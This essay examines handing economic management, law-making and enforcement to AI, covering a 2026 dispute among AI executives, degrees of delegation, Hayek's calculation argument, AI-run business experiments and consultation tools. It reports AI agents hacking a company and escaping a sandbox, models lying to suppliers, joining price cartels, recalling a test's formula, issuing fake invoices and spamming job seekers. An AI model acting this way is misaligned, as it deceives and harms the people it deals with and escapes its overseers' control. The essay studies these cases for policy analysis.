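# Handing economic management, law-making and law enforcement to AI: what people would lose and who would answer for decisions

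## What would be handed over, and in what degrees

Officials already use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft rules, screen benefit claims and summarise public consultations, and firms use it to set prices. This is usually delegation, in which an AI system takes on a task or decision but people can still review its work, reject it and take the task back. A handover would give AI final authority over some part of governing, so that people could no longer overrule it in practice, whatever the law provides. Supporters expect a handover to produce better decisions, while opponents expect people to lose control of their own societies. Much of the disagreement is about which decisions each side has in mind and how much authority AI would have over them.

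Much of this software now consists of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps, running programs, searching the web and sending messages. The "powerful AI" that Dario Amodei describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* has every interface that a person working remotely has, including a mouse and keyboard. A ministry handles most of its paperwork through the same interfaces. An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct match what the people it serves intend or value. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

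As of December 2026, AI has not reached that level in every area, but it writes most of the code at the major AI companies, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. The proof was made with Anthropic's model Claude.

### The dispute of November 2026

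The announcement came during an argument among the heads of the AI companies. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had raised the matter on 18 November in an interview with the *New York Times*. He said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly expect, or even advocate, a transfer of control to AI, which he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, think is a "terrible idea". According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he added that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. Earlier in the month he had said more bluntly that if curing cancer means people lose all voice in the future, that is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

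Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, responded to Alpöge's announcement on 22 November. Wang wrote that AI models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles are know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and found it hard to imagine people keeping control of that process if nothing constrained it. But he accused the industry of lazy thinking for treating superintelligence as inevitable and its safety as the only open question, and wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted a future "where all humans have greater agency and empowerment" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

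Three days after Wang's post, the news site Axios named Anthropic, which neither man had done. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. The reasoning she described has some merit. If AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it take charge leads to avoidable deaths and starts to look irrational, perhaps unethical. Proponents similarly argue that once statistics show driverless cars crash less, people ought to drive far less, if at all. The writer Scott Alexander defends handover in public, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of it a "silent consensus" among people who work on AI safety. Mills relied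 on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so her report is decent evidence that some people at Anthropic hold this view but poor evidence of how many do.

She had better evidence in the public statements of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a *New York Times* interview in February, he said that people will want AI to take over the decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical" cases. The same month, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. As Mills noted, he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even though they will make worse decisions.

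Amodei answered within hours, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei's main objection was that the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from start to finish. He compared AI government to autocracy, which people have long defended because it makes decisions faster, and he thought this defence failed in both cases.

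Amodei was much more favourable to giving AI autonomy over tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software end to end. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as calling more autonomy there "clearly desirable in many cases". He would still accept some limits, including curbs on AI that builds the next AI too autonomously and a slower rollout where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Elsewhere he has ruled out a state using AI for mass surveillance of its own people or mass propaganda aimed at them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

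So none of the three executives publicly favours AI government. Amodei even used Altman's phrase, "a terrible idea", for handing governance to AI. But he questioned whether his rivals meant what they said. He accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" while building the same products as everyone else, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took his side. The charge seems partly fair, but it also applies to Amodei. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September. Amodei has not said where automated AI research should stop. The Straits Times also points out that his reply did not address his own earlier remarks.

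One of those remarks raises a difficulty for Amodei's distinction. Distributing a society's resources is a different kind of work from driving a car to its destination, but someone could call both of them tasks for an AI system, just as someone could call drafting a tax code a writing job. To apply the distinction, one has to know which jobs count as governing.

### Five governing functions

There are five of them, and at present a great many people share the work.

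Statistical offices, census takers and inspectors gather information for government, and journalists and researchers gather it outside government. Residents contribute too, when they answer a consultation or complain to a councillor. Solving policy problems means turning a complaint ("the buses are always late") into a set of options with costs. Civil servants and ministers' advisers do most of that, while universities, think tanks and lobby groups press them to adopt their own proposals.

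Managing the economy differs from making and enforcing laws because nobody manages most of the economy. Finance ministries set taxes and spending, central banks set interest rates and regulators cap some prices, but firms and households settle nearly everything else by buying and selling. Handing economic management to AI would therefore displace private choices as well as official ones. Amodei's 2024 sketch, in which AI systems judge what to reward in people, would have this effect.

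Legislatures and local councils make laws, and ministers and agencies fill in the details, which often determine what effects those laws have. Police officers, tax inspectors, licensing officials, prosecutors and judges enforce them.

Unlike the design of a cancer drug, these jobs produce results that bind people who never agreed to them. A patient can refuse the drug, and a passenger in a driverless car chooses where to go. But a taxpayer who dislikes a tax still owes it, and the usual remedy is to help change the law or vote out the people who passed it. This difference seems the best way to make sense of Amodei's line, although it doesn't separate the cases completely. A driverless car puts pedestrians at risk without asking them, which is one reason governments regulate such cars.

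The driverless-car argument for handover is also weaker when applied to governing. Everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so a crash count can show that the machine drives better than a person. But people disagree about how much inequality to accept or what a city centre is for, and nobody can show that a system answers such questions better until somebody has chosen the measure. The argument keeps its strength for parts of governing where the measure is already settled, such as spotting faulty tax returns.

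### Five degrees of delegation

Knowing the function is only half of it. A city that lets AI count its traffic and a city that lets AI fine its drivers have both brought AI into government, and they have given away very different amounts of power. A rough scale has five degrees:

1. AI informs. It collects and summarises facts, and people work out what to do about them.
2. AI recommends. It proposes a specific course of action, and nothing happens until a person adopts it.
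3. AI decides unless a person vetoes. The decision takes effect after some interval if nobody with the authority to stop it does so.
4. AI decides subject to appeal. The decision takes effect at once, and a person whom it affects can ask afterwards for a reversal.
5. AI decides and revises its own mandate. It also changes the goals, limits and procedures under which it decides.

When AI only informs or recommends, nothing changes until an official acts. If everyone in the office goes home, the law stays as it was and nobody pays a new charge. Letting AI decide subject to appeal is different in kind, because its decisions take effect even if officials do nothing. The person affected must then find out about the decision, understand it, meet the deadline and argue the case, usually alone and after the harm. A veto falls between the two. Decisions still go through by default, but a responsible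 person has a chance to stop them before anyone gets hurt.

Letting the system revise its own rules and purpose also removes the fixed standard that an appeal needs. A claimant argues that the system misapplied the rule or strayed from its purpose. If the system can rewrite both, one party to the dispute can change the standard by which it is judged. This is no longer delegation, and if people cannot take the power back in practice, it is a handover.

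How much authority a system has does not depend directly on how capable it is. A crude program can issue fines subject to appeal, while a superintelligence could in principle only answer questions. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The paper suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Even with those gaps filled, the scheme would limit capability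 but not authority, so a government could still let a system well below the threshold make the final decision on who receives housing benefit.

An AI system's ability does affect its authority indirectly, though. Officials will find it hard to reject a recommendation from a system that has been right the last five hundred times, and harder still if they cannot follow its reasoning. A very capable system may therefore make the decisions in practice, even if its formal role is only to recommend.

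### Keeping the power to reverse

The same gap between form and practice exists at every point on the scale. Almost any government that adopts AI will reserve a right to overrule it, since such a clause is easy to write. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post that gives his own views and not OpenAI's, Ball (2026) calls such safeguards "parchment barriers", a term he borrows from James Madison. He argues that people can lose their power while they continue to vote as before.

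To overrule a system in practice, people have to notice that it has gone wrong, act quickly enough, and have someone who can do the job instead. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, Altman worried that AI could become so embedded in society that people cannot really understand it but have to rely on it. Society could then "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without malice on anyone's part (The Washington Times, 2025). Amodei likens political institutions, for their slowness, to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A tax authority that dismissed its assessors ten years ago may have the legal right to switch off its software but no one to do the work in its place.

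The system also has to stop when people tell it to, and the record on this from 2026 is mixed. In the summer, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Ball took the incident to show that agents can exceed their assigned tasks, and build on one another's discoveries, in ways their operators neither foresaw nor authorised. In September another OpenAI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models. The pause can be read as reassuring, since people did call a halt. But the company was halting its own research, at what it called "a real competitive cost", and a system that pays pensions would be much harder to halt because people would depend on it for their income.

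Altman also describes the bad outcome as irreversible, whether or not people intended it. In a podcast interview covered in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he said people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede control to far more capable systems, "and we can't get it back".

The formal right still matters, because officials who had the skill to take over but no legal power to do so would have to break the law. Although Ball has doubts about written guarantees, he declines to dismiss them as "mere words". Practical reversibility also doesn't require every decision to be reversible. A council that demolishes a bridge cannot get it back, but it can still decide what to build there, and residents can still replace the council.

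### One congestion charge, five degrees

A hypothetical city wants to charge drivers for entering its centre at busy times, as London, Stockholm and Singapore do. The figures below are invented.

At first AI only measures traffic, using cameras to report how many vehicles enter, when, and how long they queue. The choice of measure already influences the debate a little, because a full bus and an empty van each count as one vehicle. But councillors can ask for a count of passengers or ignore the figures, and there is no charge unless they vote for one.

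Next the council asks for a proposal. The system proposes a £9 charge between seven and ten in the morning and forecasts 15 per cent less traffic. Residents now have a specific plan to argue about. Shopkeepers want £5, hospital staff want an exemption for night shifts, and the council can grant either request or drop the charge. Councillors who vote for it can be identified and can lose their seats.

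The council then lets the system set the price itself, and the city's transport director keeps a veto. The veto's effect depends almost entirely on timing. Suppose the price changes every fifteen minutes at each of forty entry points. That makes 3,840 prices a day, and a director who spent one minute on each would need 64 hours to review them. Nobody will veto anything, except perhaps after a scandal. If the system instead publishes next month's prices, under a ceiling set by the council, residents can complain, newspapers can work out what people will pay, and the director can veto the prices before they take effect. Both versions are "AI decides unless a person vetoes", but residents can still change what they pay only in the slower one.

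After that, the system also writes the by-law. It decides who pays, who is exempt and how large the penalties are, and the by-law comes into force on publication. The system matches number plates to payments and sends out £80 fines. Drivers can appeal, and the appeal may be perfectly fair. A driver gets the £80 back if the camera misread the plate or the car belonged to a doctor on call. But suppose a home carer crosses the boundary four times a day to visit patients and thinks carers should be exempt. She has no grounds for appeal, because the system applied the by-law correctly and she objects to the by-law itself.

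Residents lose the power to change the outcome at the point where AI decides subject to appeal. They can still correct mistakes in how the system applies a rule, but they can no longer change the rule itself. Parking tribunals cannot rewrite the rules either, but councillors wrote those rules, and a motorist can also argue with the councillors or vote against them. In the imagined city, the appeal has replaced that political remedy.

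The only control residents still have is to elect a council that promises to abolish the whole scheme, provided the council has kept the power to repeal the by-law. They could not easily get carers exempted this way if the council no longer writes the exemptions. Abolition also gets harder every year that the charge pays for the buses and the city employs no traffic planners of its own.

Finally, the system revises its mandate. The council had told it to reduce delays in the centre. It finds that also charging on residential streets two miles out reduces delays further, so it extends the zone. Appeals slow down collection, so it shortens the period for lodging them. Later it replaces "reduce delays" with "keep travel times and revenue stable", which may be a more sensible goal. A resident who complains that the charge has drifted from its purpose will lose, because the system has changed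 that purpose. A new council could still shut the system down if the system obeys and somebody can run the roads the next day. A flat £5 charge that two engineers could operate from a printed schedule, and had rehearsed within the past year, would therefore be more useful to residents than any clause reserving the council's right to intervene.

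## AI management of the economy

An AI system that managed the economy could do any of three jobs. It could run firms, deciding what to make and what to charge. It could steer the whole economy through interest rates, taxes and public investment. Or it could distribute income, deciding how much each person has to spend.

People have handed AI little control of the economy so far. Software sets many prices and reorders a lot of stock, but a firm's owners can still switch it off or sack the manager who bought it. Under a full handover they could do neither. Central banks and finance ministries use computer models to forecast, and then a committee or a minister decides. After a handover, the AI's interest rate would stand even if the committee disagreed. Incomes come mostly from wages and property, and legislatures adjust them with taxes and benefits. If AI took over that adjustment too, no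 vote could change what anyone received.

### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920, long before computers existed, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began a debate about whether anybody could run an economy from the centre. Suppose a government owns every steel mill, tractor works and hospital, and has to decide whether to turn a thousand tonnes of steel into tractors or hospital beds. A private owner would compare the cost of the steel with what each product would sell for. But when the state owns everything, nobody buys or sells steel, so it has no market price. Mises concluded that the government would have no rational way to compare the two plans.

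The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange agreed that planners need prices but denied that the prices have to come from a market. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarises his proposal from the 1930s, in which a planning board announces a price for steel, raises it if factories ask for more than the mills produce, and lowers it if steel piles up. In a late essay, "The Computer and the Market", Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the whole set of equations in under a second, and that the market looked like a calculating device from before the electronic age.

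Friedrich Hayek, Mises's younger colleague, had already argued that the planner's problem was obtaining information, not solving equations. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) he wrote that the information a planner needs is "never given to a single mind", a passage that *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) quotes. For example, a foreman knows which machine is about to fail, and a shipping agent knows that a freighter is leaving half empty on Thursday. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs the argument, such knowledge is scattered, belongs to particular situations and often changes too fast to collect and use centrally. Much of it is also tacit, meaning that people act on it without being able to put it into words.

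Hayek argued that prices avoid this problem because nobody has to explain anything. If a tin mine closes, tin costs more, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without hearing about the mine.

### Which of Hayek's premises survive

The objection that planners lack computing power is the easiest to answer, and even Hayek's side has largely dropped it. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which argues for planning in physical quantities such as kilos of rice, reports that opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. But it concedes that the argument about knowledge is "still very valid", because a planner with unlimited computing power would still not know what to compute.

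Stronger AI also removes part of that difficulty. Card payments, delivery records and sensors already capture much of what only the shipping agent used to know, and an AI system can read all of it within minutes, so the point about speed is now much weaker. Tacit knowledge is harder to capture, because machine learning can pick up patterns that nobody has written down only if they leave traces in some record. The foreman's feeling about his machine might show up in vibration data, but his feeling about a new apprentice probably won't show up in any record.

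People may also hide what they know. A factory manager who expects the planner to raise next year's target has a reason to understate what the factory can do, however clever the planner is. Well-designed rules can help. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, one of the examples in *Computational foundations of the human world*, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders gain nothing by bidding less than the object is worth to them. The auctioneer computes the result centrally, but learns what the object is worth to people only because they bid for it.

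That leaves wants, which seem to me the part of Hayek's case that better AI does least to weaken.

A couple looking for a flat may want a garden at first, then see what one costs, visit nine places and happily choose a fourth-floor flat near their friends. A planner could not have looked up this preference beforehand, because the couple formed it while choosing. An AI system trained on data from millions of house-hunters might still have predicted their choice. But its prediction would depend on choices other people had made freely, and the more flats it allocated by prediction, the fewer free choices there would be for it to learn from.

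A planner can avoid this by letting people go on shopping, as Lange's original scheme did. Consumers would still choose among the goods on offer, while the planner decided which goods and factories came into existence. The planner would therefore have to guess at wants for things nobody has yet seen, and computer tests of planning have so far shown little about this. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares central planning with planning by many linked centres, but it uses an allocation problem with fixed production recipes and acknowledges that it does not yet test the methods on a common problem of discovery. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) formally states Mises's problem as whether any allocation in a given economy achieves a given policy objective. It deals only with "flesh-and-blood policy agents", so its results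 do not automatically carry over to a superintelligence.

Markets might also remain, with AI bargaining on people's behalf, as copies of Claude did in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). This keeps knowledge and decisions dispersed, as Hayek wanted, as long as the agents pursue what their owners want. One agent in the project offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls as a present for itself, and said its owner had allowed it to buy one.

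### AI-run firms

Comparing experiments with AI-run businesses gives some idea of how much this matters, since the designers supply the demand in some and the AI has to find it in others.

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, with the goal of finishing the year with as much money as possible. The model looks for suppliers, bargains by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515, about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy could make. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month.

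Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the vending machine simulation in November. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recalled from the test's published description that simulated customers buy according to a formula, which gives each product a base sales figure, a reference price and a set sensitivity to price. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as traps, and its orders were too small to get wholesale discounts. Its low score may therefore understate how well it would run a real vending machine.

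AI models have had mixed results running real shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, according to the follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The shop made a profit with newer models and better tools, but people could still manipulate the AI and it still made legal errors (The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*). The office was an easier market because customers could tell the AI what to stock. A public AI-run shop in San Francisco didn't have that help. It had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run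 Store* (2026), which passes on a local news report.

In the newest test, AI models also had to invent the business. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon five companies each. Each company had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting, and the models had 77 hours to make a profit without getting human help or sending unsolicited sales messages (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen companies lost money. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a Claude company called Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503.

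Claude made eleven of the contest's twelve sales, which together brought in $698. But GPT-6.2 Astra won on average profit by selling nothing and losing only $89 per company. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports the organisers' explanation that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, based more on pessimism than on data. Few human founders would be in profit after 77 hours either, so the losses prove little. Still, models that manage known demand well found almost no customers for their own ideas, which is the kind of difficulty Hayek's argument would predict.

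Some AI managers mistreat people as well as failing to make money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing, and Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours in a row. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, and the experimenters had to void them. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam.

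### Dishonest bargaining and price-fixing

A profitable AI manager can also be dishonest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's rates. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than any of them, so dishonesty was hardly necessary to do well.

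Andon Labs also runs a version in which models compete at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part, according to Andon Labs. This large change between versions suggests that developers can reduce open price-fixing when they try, although the testers did not isolate the cause.

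Competition law generally forbids agreements between competitors. An open cartel leaves evidence of one, such as emails, but in tacit collusion competitors keep prices high merely by reacting to one another, so there is no agreement for an investigator to find. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices for rival simulated firms. The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to collude, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level and typically captured most of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. Each program had in effect learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both prices then gradually rose back.

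Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made the result seem less relevant to real shops. But in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) gave the pricing job to agents built on GPT-4, which didn't need that practice and reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small, innocent-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. There is similar evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted pricing software.

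This matters for the calculation debate because Hayek's defence of prices assumes that they carry information about scarcity. A price that two programs keep high between them carries less of that information. The economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, whom *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* cites, stress that how well a market handles information depends on competition and on the institutions around it. An economy of AI-run firms could therefore still look like a market but handle information less well, which would weaken the case for having one.

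### Interest rates and public investment

Central banking is a good precedent for supporters of handover. Many democracies already let unelected experts set interest rates, for fear that politicians would cut them before elections. Supporters can fairly ask why an AI that forecasts better should not do the same. Part of the answer is that the legislature can rewrite a central bank's mandate and the government can appoint a new governor when the old one's term ends. A handover would end both powers. Somebody also has to decide how many jobs are worth losing to reach an inflation target a year sooner, which the target itself does not settle.

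Experiments have stayed well short of handing economic management to AI. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai (2025) asked a ChatGPT model to manage a bank's cash during a simulated day of payments. Without special training, the model kept a sensible reserve and put urgent payments first. This work is useful but routine, and a treasurer can check it the same day.

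Kazakhstan has gone further with public investment, at least formally. Its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, holds the state's stakes in oil and gas, mining, energy and the railways. In October 2025 the fund presented an AI system called SKAI as a director "with voting rights" (Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025)). SKAI draws on the fund's regulations and on board decisions since 2008. The prime minister chairs the board, and a government notice records the first meeting in which SKAI took part (the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*).

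SKAI is one of eight members in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, so its vote can matter only when the seven people are almost evenly split. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft stock-market listing document for the state railway company, describes SKAI more modestly than the announcement did, as an additional member "on a pilot basis". The government owns all the fund's shares and can remove any director, so this is delegation, far short of a handover.

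SKAI's legal position is less clear. Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* considers whether the board's decisions could be challenged in court because of SKAI's presence. Under Kazakh law, a shareholder can contest a decision that breaks procedural rules, as can a director who voted against it or missed the meeting. The only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so a challenge would probably have to come from one of the other directors.

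### Wages when AI can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to pay if AI managers, and AI workers under them, eventually became good enough. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. His model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the know-how to do every kind of valuable work with computing power, or "compute", and it assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

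Restrepo divides work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food. Supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality, is valued but isn't needed for growth. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may also keep doing some of it, and some supplementary work stays with people. Restrepo lists decision making and policing as likely bottlenecks and judicial work as possibly supplementary. He offers these only as illustrations, but if they are right, much of governing would be automated.

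Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, a person's labour is worth the compute that it saves. In symbols, the wage for a skill approaches

W = A × C

where C is the compute needed to replace a person with that skill at the most demanding task they can do, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Take an accountant whose yearly work would need 1,000 units of compute, at a time when each unit produces £30 of output. The accountant earns £30,000. If the economy then doubles its compute, output roughly doubles too, but A and C stay where they were and so does the salary. People in supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn less than this ceiling, since otherwise it would pay to automate them.

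Labour's share of national income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that the human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second, and that the world's computers might in the long run reach 10^54. Even ten billion brains together would perform only a tiny fraction of that.

However, total wages do not fall below their pre-AGI level. If one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would make as much there as they used to earn. If wages outside had dropped below the old level, moving these workers would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges work so that no such move can raise output, which means total wages cannot have dropped.

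The proof covers wages as a whole, but Restrepo shows that particular workers can lose badly, especially if a breakthrough suddenly automates the last task that used their skill. It assumes competitive markets, which the experiments on collusion give some reason to doubt. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, the people in the AI-free zone have to bid for it against the owners of data centres. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents combined would still rise. However, a worker who rents pays land rents rather than receiving them, and so could still lose.

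Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend the model for defining AGI in economic terms and for deriving striking predictions from so few assumptions. The prediction about shares of income matters most for control of the economy. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100, 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners of property. AI then raises output to 600 while wages stay at 60. If prices hold steady, no worker is poorer, but the share of all spending that wages pay for falls from 60 to 10 per cent.

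Firms make what people with money will buy, and that holds for AI-run firms too. In the first economy a company that ignored wage earners gave up most of its possible sales. In the second it gives up a tenth, and may sensibly put its effort into whatever the owners of compute want. Workers also lose ground in any contest for things that AI can't multiply, such as a house near the sea. (Governments would feel the same shift, because wages would make up much less of what they can tax.)

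Restrepo mentions two possible remedies, a universal income and treating compute as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. Suppose the state in the example collected a fifth of the 540 that now goes to owners and paid it to workers. Workers would then have 168 to spend, or 28 per cent of the total. To get back to 60 per cent, they would need 300 of the 540, more than half. Whoever set the fraction collected would have more influence over what the economy produced than all the wage earners together.

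### Amodei's sketch of AI distributing resources

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei considered letting AI manage the economy. He imagined AI systems judging what to reward in people, with their judgment ultimately "derived from human values" (quoted in Mills). He listed this speculation alongside other possibilities, including a large universal basic income, and wrote that all of them had plenty of possible problems.

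The idea has some merit. Wages already reward luck and scarcity as much as effort, and a man who looks after his mother at home earns nothing for it. If labour no longer earns much of the national income, a society that wants to reward some conduct more than other conduct will need another way to do it. An AI system could detect acts of kindness that no employer pays for.

Human values do not determine a single pay scale. One person would pay carers the most, another would pay inventors the most, and a third would pay everyone the same. If an AI system chooses among these views, it settles the question before people have debated it.

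The sketch would also make people's income depend on the approval of AI systems. An employee who dislikes what one boss rewards can look for another, but someone whose whole income depends on how AI systems judge their life has no alternative if the systems agree. The pricing experiments suggest that separate systems can converge without anyone arranging it. People would have good reason to live in whatever way scored well. They would also try to cheat, as staff at Anthropic did to get a few tungsten cubes, but with far more at stake.

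Workers can bargain over wages because employers need their work. In Amodei's sketch, the AI economy does not depend on the people it supports for anything, so they would have nothing to bargain with. According to Mills, Elon Musk has said for years that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", which describes that relationship fairly exactly. A universal income fixed by law would leave people just as unnecessary to production, but nobody would have to earn an AI's approval to receive it, and voters could still raise it.

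## AI in fact-finding, policy analysis and law-making

Voters who want a higher universal income, or a congestion charge exemption for home carers, need someone to turn that wish into law. Officials collect facts, consult the public and work out options. Lawyers draft a text, politicians weigh the interests it affects, and a legislature or minister adopts it. AI already does part of the work at most of these steps, often well. But some of the choices made in that work determine who gains and who loses, and the legislators who vote on the law may never see those choices.

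### Collecting facts

AI can read far more than the staff of any office can. A ministry could use it to go through all its inspection reports overnight. But someone still has to decide what to measure. An unemployment figure that leaves out people who have given up looking for work can be accurate, yet a government can lower it by discouraging people from looking.

AI has also made some evidence easier to fake. In October 2023 Britain's health department consulted the public on restricting disposable vapes and received 118,756 responses. The department identified 76 per cent of them as fraudulent, according to a University of Edinburgh study described in a newspaper report cited in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026). Almost all the automated replies opposed the restrictions, while 79.6 per cent of the valid replies supported them. If the department had counted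 every response, support would have been roughly 19 per cent.

A filter that removes bot replies from a public consultation needs a definition of a bot. People who paste in a charity's model letter are real, but their replies look almost identical. A filter that treats identical wording as a sign of fraud would delete those replies, so whoever sets the filter partly decides who counts as part of the public.

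### Summarising what the public said

The Incubator for AI, a unit of the UK government, built a tool called Consult to read consultation responses. Consult proposes a list of themes from all the replies to a question, and the officials running the consultation can add, edit or remove themes. A language model then assigns one or more of the approved themes to each reply, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up. Officials delegate the reading and sorting but still control the themes and decide what to do about them.

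The unit tested Consult in 2025 on a consultation about disability benefits. According to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 responses, and in the main phase they left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 per cent of responses. Consult did equally well on responses from disabled and non-disabled people. The evaluation also measures how closely Consult matched reviewers with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If a reviewer thinks two themes apply to a response and Consult finds only one, the score is 0.67. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, higher than the average of 0.710 between pairs of reviewers.

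The unit concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, but the comparison favoured Consult. Reviewers saw Consult's themes before they chose their own, and changed only what looked wrong. Suppose Consult picks themes A and B, one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Consult scores 0.8 against each reviewer, but the reviewers score 0.67 against each other, because each made a change that the other did not. This design can easily make Consult agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other, even when it has missed a theme that both noticed.

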